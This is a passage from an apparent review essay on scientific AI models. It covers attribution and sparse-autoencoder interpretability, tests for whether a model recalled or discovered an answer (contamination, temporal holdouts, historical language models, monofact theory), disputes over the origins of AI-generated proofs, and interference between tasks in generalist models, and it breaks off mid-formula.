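### Testing against a known network

Nobody has a complete list of regulatory links for a real cell. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* by simulating cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they had specified. They used an attribution method that works backwards through the model, layer by layer, to divide a prediction among the input genes rather than among training examples.

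They first applied it to real blood and brain cells, using simple classifiers that identify a cell's type from the final layer of scGPT or Cell2Sentence, a language model adapted to read cells as lists of genes. The genes that contributed most included many established markers, the genes biologists use to recognise cell types. Ranking genes by contribution found the markers much better than ranking them by expression. When two closely related types shared a pair of markers, those markers mattered almost only in combination with other genes. The most strongly expressed genes also contributed most, but Cell2Sentence lists these genes first, so the model could be relying partly on their position.

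For the simulated cells, they pretrained scGPT from scratch on 8 million undisturbed cells, then trained it together with a second model to predict the effects of changing one gene. This gave scGPT the kind of data that Geneformer's pretraining lacked. Its predictions captured the direction of the largest effects fairly well, but their error across all genes was larger than the error from always predicting the average disturbed cell.

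Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then compared the attributions with the true network and with 999 rewired versions of it, in which every gene kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. The contribution of a changed gene's own expression identified its direct targets in the true network modestly but significantly better than in the rewired ones, but it did not show whether the gene raised or lowered their expression. The regulatory signal in the simulated data was much clearer than any the researchers recovered from the model.

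They next simulated a realistic case in which a biologist has checked only the six genes that respond most strongly to each change. The attributions looked successful when compared with randomly chosen targets, or with targets swapped between experiments, but did no better than chance when compared with the rewired networks. The attributions identified genes that respond strongly, but did not distinguish direct targets from genes further down the chain. With only the two easier comparisons, they would have reported that the model had learned regulation.

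Attribution was more useful as a check on the model. Predictions tended to be better when a larger share of the contributions came from the input that specifies which gene was changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was still 0.67 after controlling for simple properties of the predictions. Users could therefore treat a low share as a sign of a poor prediction, even when they have no measurements to compare it with.

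### A physics model with known equations

In fluid dynamics, missing annotations are less of an excuse, because physicists know the equations. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, examined Walrus, a foundation model that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials move. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and obtained more than 20,000 features. To decide which to look at first, they used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling. In two dimensions it is

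E = ½ ∫ ω² dA,

where ω is the local rate of rotation and the integral covers the whole area.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tested Walrus on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, under several simulation settings. If the model had one internal component for each physical process, the same features should play the same roles in every setting. Some groups of features recurred in similar roles, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond neatly to the standard ways physicists break a flow into parts. The model's predictions also had systematic errors, with energy and structures sometimes too spread out and sometimes too concentrated. They linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active.

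Walrus may represent the flow in an unfamiliar but valid way, since the same motion can be broken down in many ways. It may also rely on patterns that work only for certain settings, which would fit both the intermittent features and the errors. Or the autoencoder may have split up a consistent representation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot distinguish between these explanations using one layer and one kind of autoencoder, and they leave the question open.

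### The model and the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that results like these reveal a basic limit of interpretability, which is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Training rewards a network for accurate predictions but doesn't require it to organise its knowledge around the mechanisms that produced the data. Researchers who examine the network may therefore find a different computation that also predicts well. Their examples are the cell models and a study of planetary orbits in which networks predicted trajectories accurately without learning Newton's laws. They conclude that researchers must build explanatory structure into training because it can't simply be extracted afterwards.

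Other work supports the premise that features in protein models don't reflect only the biology. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* reports that features in ESM-2, which uses the sequence on both sides of a hidden residue, are more closely tied to local structure than features in RITA, which processes the sequence in one direction. Features can differ even between autoencoders trained on the same hidden states. When Jedryszek and Crook compared three that differed only in their random starting point, the best feature for a given amino acid recurred 56 percent of the time, compared with only 15 percent for the best feature for an annotated function.

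Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, add that any fluent reader can check the grammar of a language model's output, but the rules of biological sequences are largely unknown. They compare the task to deciphering an extinct language, where no speaker can confirm a reading. It is hard to know whether a biological model that does well on a test has learned a general principle or a shortcut.

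Researchers who use these tools for discovery can accept all this and still treat features as a source of hypotheses. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) speak of "studying the model to study the biology". The Nudix feature led to a claim about a protein that is correct whatever computation ESM-2 performs. On this view, whether the model has the right mechanism matters little, so long as its features lead to true claims often enough to justify testing them.

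Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. A feature can point to an unlabelled binding site even if the model has not learned why the site binds, and the protein studies give good reason to expect more such finds. Posner and colleagues want an explanation of why it binds. The cell studies support their position for regulation, where biologists want to know the mechanism itself. Their conclusion about training has weaker support. The failures they cite suggest that the models had not learned the mechanism, in which case no method could have extracted it. They don't show that extraction would fail on a model that had learned it.

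### From a feature to an experiment

A claim that begins with a feature can go through four stages of checking, each of which excludes a different mistake.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find the feature, and repeat the search on a model with shuffled weights | The pattern is in the raw input and needed no learning | The feature may be a product of the autoencoder |
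| Compare it with annotations on new examples, against a suitable background | The match is a coincidence or reflects a simpler property | The model may not use the feature |
| Change the feature while the model runs | The feature has no effect on the output | The model may be wrong about nature |
| Test the resulting claim in a laboratory | The claim is false for the cases tested | The model may have been right for another reason |

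Comparison with annotations is by far the most common check, but like a probe, it can't show that the model uses the information it finds. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in some attention heads of protein models, up to 63 percent of the strongest links connect residues that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. The review cautions that this doesn't prove the model relies on structure for its predictions.

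Simon and Zou tested directly whether ESM-2 uses certain features in its predictions. These features are active on every third residue in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that spacing. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later, then strengthened the features only at the visible glycine. The model became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. Strengthening features that only detect glycine changed the prediction just at the position where they were strengthened, so the features active on every third residue carried information about the spacing. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) used the same approach for a more complex target, making ESM-2 generate sequences with zinc finger domains.

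In genomics, Nagai and colleagues recommend two ways to test a motif's effect on a model's predictions. Removing the motif from a DNA sequence tests whether it is necessary for the predicted activity, and inserting it into many random sequences tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests measure only the model's predictions, which could be consistently wrong.

Existing laboratory data can provide a first external test of features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares them with deep mutational scanning, a laboratory method that measures the effects of many mutations in a protein. Mutations that weakened a feature such as "ATP binding site" at more positions caused a greater loss of function in the experiments, although the autoencoder had not been trained on those measurements. This links the features to real damage, but it is less clear that each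 feature identifies the right cause, because ESM-2 is already good at predicting which mutations are harmful, and a harmful mutation might weaken many features at once.

New claims drawn from a model's features need to be tested with new experiments. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It found residues already known to stabilise nanobodies, along with others that nobody had described. Finding the known residues makes the new candidates more credible, but testing the candidates directly requires mutating each one and measuring the temperature at which the protein unfolds.

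Laboratory tests of a model's designs do not always test the descriptions of its features. Biohub (2026) used ESMFold2, a structure-prediction model built on ESMC, to design proteins that bind to five proteins important in cancer and immunity. It reports that 36 to 88 percent of the small designed proteins and 15 to 29 percent of the antibody-based designs bound their targets in experiments. This is strong evidence that the two models together have learned a good deal about how proteins bind, but the designs would have worked just as well if every description of ESMC's 16,000 features were wrong.

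## Telling a recalled answer from a discovered one

A laboratory test can show that a model's proposal is right, but not whether the model inferred it or recalled it from its training data. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan and colleagues separated the two by training models only on papers published before a certain year, then checking the predictions against later papers.

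Their method gives every word in about 3.3 million abstracts a list of 200 numbers, called its embedding, and adjusts the numbers until a word's embedding predicts the words around it. Words that occur in similar company end up with similar embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A compound could rank high even if no abstract had mentioned it together with that word, because the words that usually surround it also surround known thermoelectrics. They repeated the ranking using only abstracts published before a cutoff year, for cutoffs from 2001 to 2018. On average, a top-50 material was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen candidate to be studied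 as a thermoelectric within five years. CuGaTe₂ entered the top five materials four years before anyone published it as a thermoelectric.

The embeddings cannot have recalled these results, since the abstracts reporting them did not yet exist. But the main test counted the materials that researchers later studied, whether or not they worked. Researchers read the same abstracts, so the embeddings may partly have predicted what the field would try next. The approach also requires a model small enough to retrain for every cutoff year. Nobody can do that with a leading language model, so researchers must look for signs of recall in a model already trained on nearly everything.

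### Tests for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Researchers can search for it if the data are public. Otherwise they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, to try several ways of doing this on six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, which newer models have since overtaken.

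If a model has memorised a question's wording, rewording the question should lower the model's score. Models' average accuracy on 100 questions fell from 61.5 to 56.4 percent after rewording, and to 54.5 percent when the questions described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But rewording can also lower scores by making a question ambiguous or adding a step of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions, so the rewriting itself evidently affected the scores. The averages also include 29 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that should do far better, which suggests a fault in the scoring.

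A more basic problem is that rewording detects memorised wording but not memorised answers. Allen-Zhu and Li found, using invented biographies, that a model trained on many wordings of a fact learns to retrieve it from new ones. A model that only recalls the band gap of gallium arsenide would therefore pass the test easily.

In a completion test, researchers give the model the start of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does so for a long and unusual passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data. Failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn what a passage states without being able to reproduce it, and its developer may have trained it not to.

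Partial reconstruction is a less demanding test of recall. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong answer from each of 513 multiple-choice questions, told the model which answer was right, and asked for the missing text. On average, the models reproduced the wrong answer exactly 14 percent of the time and got at least half of its tokens 46 percent of the time. When the researchers hid a word in the question instead, the models supplied it 47 percent of the time. The researchers flagged 72.5 percent of the questions as contaminated, counting any question for which the model supplied either the hidden word or at least half of the wrong answer's tokens. But when they searched the web, they found much of the wording together with the correct answer for only 13.8 percent of the same questions.

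The higher figure depends on an unrealistic baseline. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance of guessing a hidden word at 0.002 percent, which assumes that a model without contamination would pick words at random, but pretraining teaches models to predict words from context. Some wrong answers are predictable too. For example, certain MMLU questions about ethics offer the four combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", so any three reveal the fourth. Exact reconstruction of a long, arbitrary wrong answer is much better evidence of contamination. The paper also estimates that contamination adds about 4 points to accuracy, but this figure was calculated by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not measured.

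Replacing the names in a question disguises it more than rewording does. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a language model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two proposals reinterpreted the existing evidence, for instance relativistic mass or Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right 87 percent of the time when the episode's names were visible and 48 percent, no better than guessing, when other labels replaced them. The paper concludes that the model behaves as though it were recalling the history. That seems likely for the three historical episodes, but the other two were made up as controls, and accuracy on those also fell, from 83 to 25 percent. The model can hardly have recalled them, so removing the names must also have made the task harder to understand.

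### Two routes for later knowledge

A temporal holdout is a test built only from facts that became known after the model's training data ended. It is the large-model version of what Tshitoyan and colleagues did. The answer can still leak in two ways. The system may search for documents and find the paper that contains the answer (leakage through retrieval), or the model may have learned the answer in training (leakage through weights).

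Researchers can stop a model from looking up the answer by restricting its search. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of AI agents could propose the methods that machine learning researchers published in 2026. The agents could search only papers from before January 1 of that year. But the team had trained the agents by rewarding proposals that resembled those in 14,500 papers published after that date, and drew the 277 test papers at random from the same collection. The agents could therefore have learned which ideas were popular in 2026 without finding a test paper.

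Leakage through weights is harder to stop. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current model to answer as if it were an earlier year does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. Testing on papers published after a model's training data ended avoids this problem if the date is right. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that all but one of the research agents it tested did worse on such papers than on older ones. Recall of the older papers would explain the drop, but the newer papers might also pose harder problems, and some of the dates were estimates.

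Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tried to measure how much leakage through weights matters by including a method without weights. The task was to generate astronomy research questions from papers published through 2020. GPT-4.1 read some of the abstracts and proposed questions. Separately, a simple program looked for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, for example about whether a planet's atmosphere contains a certain molecule. Either GPT-4.1 put the disagreement into words or the program inserted it into a fixed sentence. An automated judge then compared each question with papers from 2021 to 2026.

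| Source of the 125 questions | Taken up by later papers | Answered | Premise overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Disagreements, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Disagreements, in a fixed sentence | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Random claims, in a fixed sentence | 73% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's training data included papers from the test period, and its questions resembled the later literature more closely than those of nearly every other method in the study. Yet later papers answered its questions about as rarely as they answered questions about random claims, because GPT-4.1's questions tended to be so broad that almost any paper touched on them without settling them. The program's fixed sentences could not draw on recall and did at least as well, so the disagreements in the old papers contained useful information about what researchers would resolve next.

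Mao then varied the cutoff date. GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, so if its questions had relied on remembered results, fewer should have been answered when only papers from 2025 and 2026 could answer them. The share answered was 16.0 percent in that case and 14.7 percent with the three earlier cutoffs. This is reassuring for this task, though each combination of method and cutoff had only about 50 questions. The labels are also not very reliable. When two people independently judged a sample, their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparisons between methods held under three different judges, but the individual percentages depend on the judge.

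The cleanest temporal holdout uses facts that nobody knows yet. In August 2026, Mao published 200 questions whose answers will be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. No model that existed when the questions were fixed can have read those papers, but the results will not be available for years.

### A language model from 1930

Another way to stop leakage through weights is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on text from the web. Comparing the two shows the effect of the training data.

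The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad transcription. Old text exists only on paper and must be transcribed. In a controlled experiment, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30 percent as efficient as training on human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

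A model trained only on old text makes possible some tests of generalisation that a modern model does not. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. Every program it got right was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a very small achievement, but it is hard to explain as recall, because no text from 1930 contains Python.

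#### How later knowledge got in

Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination by construction, which is true only if every document is dated correctly. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-weight model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had filtered the training text for anachronistic phrases, but a misdated modern document, or a later introduction to an old book, can get past the filter.

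Attempts to improve the model can also introduce modern knowledge. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. To train talkie to hold conversations, the team used one Claude model to judge its replies and another to chat with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably shaped its behaviour.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how much knowledge such models contain from after their training cutoff. They trained TypewriterLM, with about 7 billion weights, on text from 1700 to 1913. Then they described historical events to TypewriterLM, talkie and several other models, and asked each what had happened and in what year. The conversational version of talkie gave a full and correct answer for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When the year didn't have to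 be right, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 percent. TypewriterLM fully recalled 6.2 percent of the earlier events and 0.1 percent of the later ones.

Those leakage figures are probably too low, because a model that can recall only a third of the events it was meant to learn will also fail to recall much of the later information that leaked into its training data. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller historical model, showed no leakage, but it also got no events right from before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publication series that began before 1913. The library catalogue listed the year each series started, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

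#### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such tests and notes that a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted a version of this one. If a model succeeded, researchers would have to rule out that it had learned relativity from a few misdated textbooks. According to the model page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900, another historical model, includes some text from after 1900. The page describes a stricter version for physics.

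Failure would be even harder to interpret because current historical models are weak at science. On difficult multiple-choice school science questions, Luo and colleagues measured scores of 35.6 percent for talkie and 27.9 percent for TypewriterLM. A modern model with only 4 billion weights scored 51.6 percent. A model that struggles with school science would probably fail to discover general relativity even if the text available in 1911 contained every clue it needed.

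### Facts that occur once

Tests with a cutoff date check whether a particular answer was new to the model. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how many new and true answers a model can be expected to give, and relates that number to the model's training data.

Their theory begins with monofacts, which are facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If each of N documents states one fact, the monofact rate is

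μ = (number of monofacts) / N.

This rate estimates how much the data have left out. Suppose a random document states fact s with probability p_s. The fact then occurs exactly once in N documents with probability N p_s (1 − p_s)^(N−1), so the expected monofact rate is

Σ p_s (1 − p_s)^(N−1).

The chance that one further document states a fact missing from the first N is, on average,

Σ p_s (1 − p_s)^N.

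The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p_s in each term, and that factor is close to 1 for any rare fact. If 300 out of 1,000 documents state facts found nowhere else in the collection, about 30 percent of further documents would state a fact not in the collection.

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to argue that language models must hallucinate, or produce false statements. A well-calibrated model produces familiar facts about as often as they occur in the world, which leaves roughly μ of its output for statements it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Under these assumptions, nearly everything in that share is false, and the model would almost never discover anything.

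#### One discovery for four mistakes

Scientists can usually tell a plausible conjecture from nonsense, so Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements look alike. They define a frontier of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. An example might be a statement about a new compound that replaces one element of a known compound with a chemically similar one. Each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data.

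If the model produces frontier statement s with probability f(s), its expected discoveries D and hallucinations H on the frontier are

D = Σ f(s) P(s is true)

H = Σ f(s) [1 − P(s is true)].

No statement on the frontier is more likely than β to be true, so D is at most β times the total of f(s), and H is at least 1 − β times that total. The same reasoning with α gives the other side of

α / (1 − α) ≤ D / H ≤ β / (1 − β).

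With β = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.2/0.8, so the model can be expected to make at most one discovery for every four hallucinations. With α and β both at 0.5, the expected ratio is one to one. Better training can't raise the limit, because the probabilities depend on the information in the data, not on the model. False statements from outside the frontier lower the overall ratio.

The limit applies to what a model proposes before anyone checks it, so a laboratory that can test five compounds may be content if one works. The theory also fits mathematics badly, because its probabilities leave out the work of drawing conclusions from what is already known. Whether a theorem is true already follows from the axioms, so Uzunoglu and colleagues' framework would class it with the statements that the data settle, even if the shortest proof takes years to find.

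A second result relates discoveries to the monofact rate. Leaving out terms that shrink as the data grow, the model's expected share of discoveries lies within

α (1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ D ≤ β (μ + c).

Here c is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and c is negligible, between 1.5 and 6 percent of the model's statements should be discoveries. Nobody knows α and β for a real science, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that these values are hard to estimate. Researchers can still test the prediction that a higher monofact rate leads to more discoveries.

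#### Crystals and DNA

In the materials experiment, a model had to give a crystal's exact chemical formula from a list of elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms, without being told which element was at each position. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the Materials Project as it stood in November 2024, then tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models' original training data end before November 2024.

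The researchers counted combinations of elements, such as iron and oxygen, instead of facts. A training example was a monofact if no other example had the same combination. They built training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models found more of the correct formulas as this share rose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got at least one of 16 attempts right for 21.3 percent of materials when its training set had no monofacts, 22.5 percent when half the examples were monofacts, and 27.8 percent when all were. The gain was modest, and most of it came as the share rose from 50 to 100 percent.

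These may not all have been discoveries. Chemists may describe a compound long before it enters a particular database, so its formula could have been in the models' pretraining text. Uzunoglu and colleagues report that the new materials' structure files were less predictable to the original models than those of the training materials. This counts against simple recall, but a known compound can have an unfamiliar file. Lucky guesses also contributed, since gpt-oss-20b still got 13.9 percent right when given only the list of elements.

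The second stage of fine-tuning was another possible source of leakage. Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, wrote worked explanations for the training examples, and its own training data may have covered materials added in 2025. But this can't explain the trend, which was already present after the first stage, before the models were trained on any explanations.

The genomics experiment used stretches of DNA 200 letters long. The model had to find the single edit that produced a given change in gene activity in three types of human cell. An example counted as a monofact if no other example shared more than 150 letters with it. Here too, discoveries rose steadily with the monofact rate, for both models and after both stages of training.

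#### What else could explain the trend

A training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements, so greater diversity might be the real cause of the increase in discoveries. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues drew every training set of 10,000 examples from exactly 5,000 combinations and varied only how the examples were spread among them. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. This rules out the number of combinations as the explanation, but raising the monofact rate in this setup also makes the remaining combinations repeat more often. With no monofacts, every combination has two examples. At a rate of 40 percent, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. Some of the improvement could come from seeing those 1,000 combinations more often.

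After three or five passes over the same second-stage data instead of one, the number of discoveries no longer depended on the monofact rate. Extra passes led to more discoveries when there were few monofacts, but fewer when there were many. Calibration error had grown most in the sets with many monofacts, as the theory predicts if calibration matters. More reasoning before each answer raised the number of discoveries without changing how that number varied with the monofact rate.

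Monofacts from one science sometimes helped models in the other. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on both materials and DNA, it generally found more materials as the monofact rate of the DNA data rose, though not at every step. Models trained on DNA alone found far fewer materials, and the monofact rate made no difference.

The monofact rate's effect on false answers depended on the test. On unseen materials from the same 2024 version of the database, discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the rate, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, nearly everything the model proposed was already outside its training set, and a higher monofact rate turned some of the hallucinations into discoveries.

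These results connect discovery to the make-up of the fine-tuning data, but there may be a simpler explanation than the theory's. Choosing examples so that few combinations repeat may just push the model to learn patterns that hold across combinations instead of details about each one. It doesn't change how much of chemistry remains unknown. The experiments also don't show what happens in pretraining, where a model usually forgets a fact that appears only once in its data. Even an accurate estimate of how many answers in a thousand are discoveries would not identify which ones they are.

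### Correct proofs with disputed origins

In mathematics, if a computer has checked every step of a proof, the result is true and no further experiment is needed. Three recent cases show that such a check can still leave entirely open whether a model recalled the answer or discovered it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported the dispute over credit that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into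 its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

OpenAI has nevertheless said that it could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had improved its models. Both statements can be true if recent prompts came too late for training but older ones did not. De-identification removes names and other personal details but can leave a mathematical idea intact. Still, the possibility that such data improved a model does not show that the model took this method from the two mathematicians. Practice on hard mathematics could improve a model generally without giving it anyone's unpublished argument, and people working on a famous problem often arrive at similar methods independently.

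In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down in the same way with no outside force. This makes it more credible that they had a promising approach, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in September.

A test for leakage through weights would miss a hint given in the agents' instructions, which is a possibility at issue in this dispute. Someone at OpenAI could have heard that a certain method looked promising and pointed the agents towards it. That would matter because knowing which of several methods will work can be a large part of solving a problem. Influence functions might in principle estimate how much a set of training data contributed to the proof, but they could not detect such a hint. Investigators would need the agents' instructions, the dates on which OpenAI collected its training data, and the messages of the people who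 set up the run.

In the Yang–Mills case, the complaint is about missing credit for earlier work, not secret access to it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof the following month. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. A proof checker could not have caught this, because it tests only whether each step follows from the ones before. A proof can combine borrowed steps with new ones, so there may be no single answer to whether the whole proof was recalled or discovered.

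In one case from cryptography, two AI-assisted proofs establish the same result. A second valid proof adds little certainty to a result that was already proved, and it is weak evidence that the two were discovered independently. Both systems may have learned from the same papers, or one team may have heard about the other's approach. Comparing the arguments can help, since two proofs that share an unusual and unnecessary step probably share a source. Dated drafts and records of what each system could read would be better evidence.

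## Why one model for many scientific tasks is harder to check

A proof checker works the same way for fluid dynamics as for number theory, but predictions about crystals, proteins and fluids have no common checker. A scientific model that makes all three therefore needs a different test for each. Because these tasks share weights and hidden states in a generalist model, the difficulty goes beyond the extra work of running separate tests. Changing the model for one task can alter its answers in another, and success in one task may be little evidence of success in the rest.

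### The same parts in different roles

Researchers who know what an attention head does in one task may not know what it does in another. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five open models prompts stating whether links exist from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. Using the same stated facts, they asked either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether A links directly to C. They then slightly changed the output of one head and measured how later parts of the network responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled an early head's influence on a later head, but reduced its influence on a later hidden state.

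In two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, Mohapatra and Bassett altered an early hidden state so that the model answered about a different link from the one named in the instruction. The same heads then responded to that other link. The researchers also tried to predict how a later head would react to a change in an earlier one. Using measurements from the current task instead of an average over both tasks reduced the prediction error by 53.6 percent in Gemma but only 5.0 percent in Qwen. How much a head's role depends on the task therefore varies a good deal between models.

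A generalist model would be easier to check if different tasks mostly used different parts of it. *CASS* (2026) selects the 20% of attention heads most selective for each task and reports little overlap between most domains, with moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But this selection excludes heads that contribute about equally to all tasks, which are the ones that make a generalist model hard to check.

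### An update for one task can change another

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) estimated which components of four language models, with 0.1 to 7 billion weights, mattered most for classifying sentiment, answering questions and translating. Fine-tuning a model on one of these tasks generally made it worse at a different kind of task, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning preserved some of the performance the model would otherwise have lost, so the overlap was at least part of the cause.

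The layers that changed most during fine-tuning were often not the ones that mattered most for the task, so a developer can't decide which tasks to retest just by finding the layers that changed most. These results come from small models and ordinary language tasks, and scientific models may behave differently.

Freezing a task's weights does not always preserve performance on that task. *SceneMiner* (2026) describes a driving model in which several small output networks read from the same shared hidden states. Upgrading the network that predicts motion cut its error by almost a factor of ten, but the networks that label scenes and estimate risk became much worse, although their weights had not changed. If a frozen network computes w · h from a shared hidden state h, and the upgrade changes h by Δ, the network's output changes by w · Δ.

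The remedy was to initialize the new components so that they changed nothing at first, and to freeze every parameter that affected the shared states. A fourth output network, used for retrieval, was unaffected because the upgrade did not change its inputs. Testers therefore need to know both the weights and the hidden states that a task depends on.

### Good orbits and bad forces

A model can also do one task almost perfectly and fail at a closely related one. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation,

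F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, and applies far beyond orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would make the same step.

They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

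Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the model's predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

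F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they replaced the model with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so neither the data nor the search program was to blame.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas come from one task, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law. It is more cautious to conclude only that the model's force predictions follow no single simple law, without inferring that the network contains five.

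#### The inductive bias probe

The force task might be unrepresentative, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data are consistent with several. The probe examines how a model generalises after a little further training, unlike probes that read hidden states.

In the simplest case, a marker starts at the first of five positions on a line, and a sequence of letters moves it left or right. The sequences R and RRL both leave it at the second position. If a pretrained model keeps track of the position, it should treat them alike in any new task that depends only on position. The test has three steps:

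1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
2. Record its predictions for other sequences.
3. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

Two scores summarise the results:

R = P(same prediction | same position)

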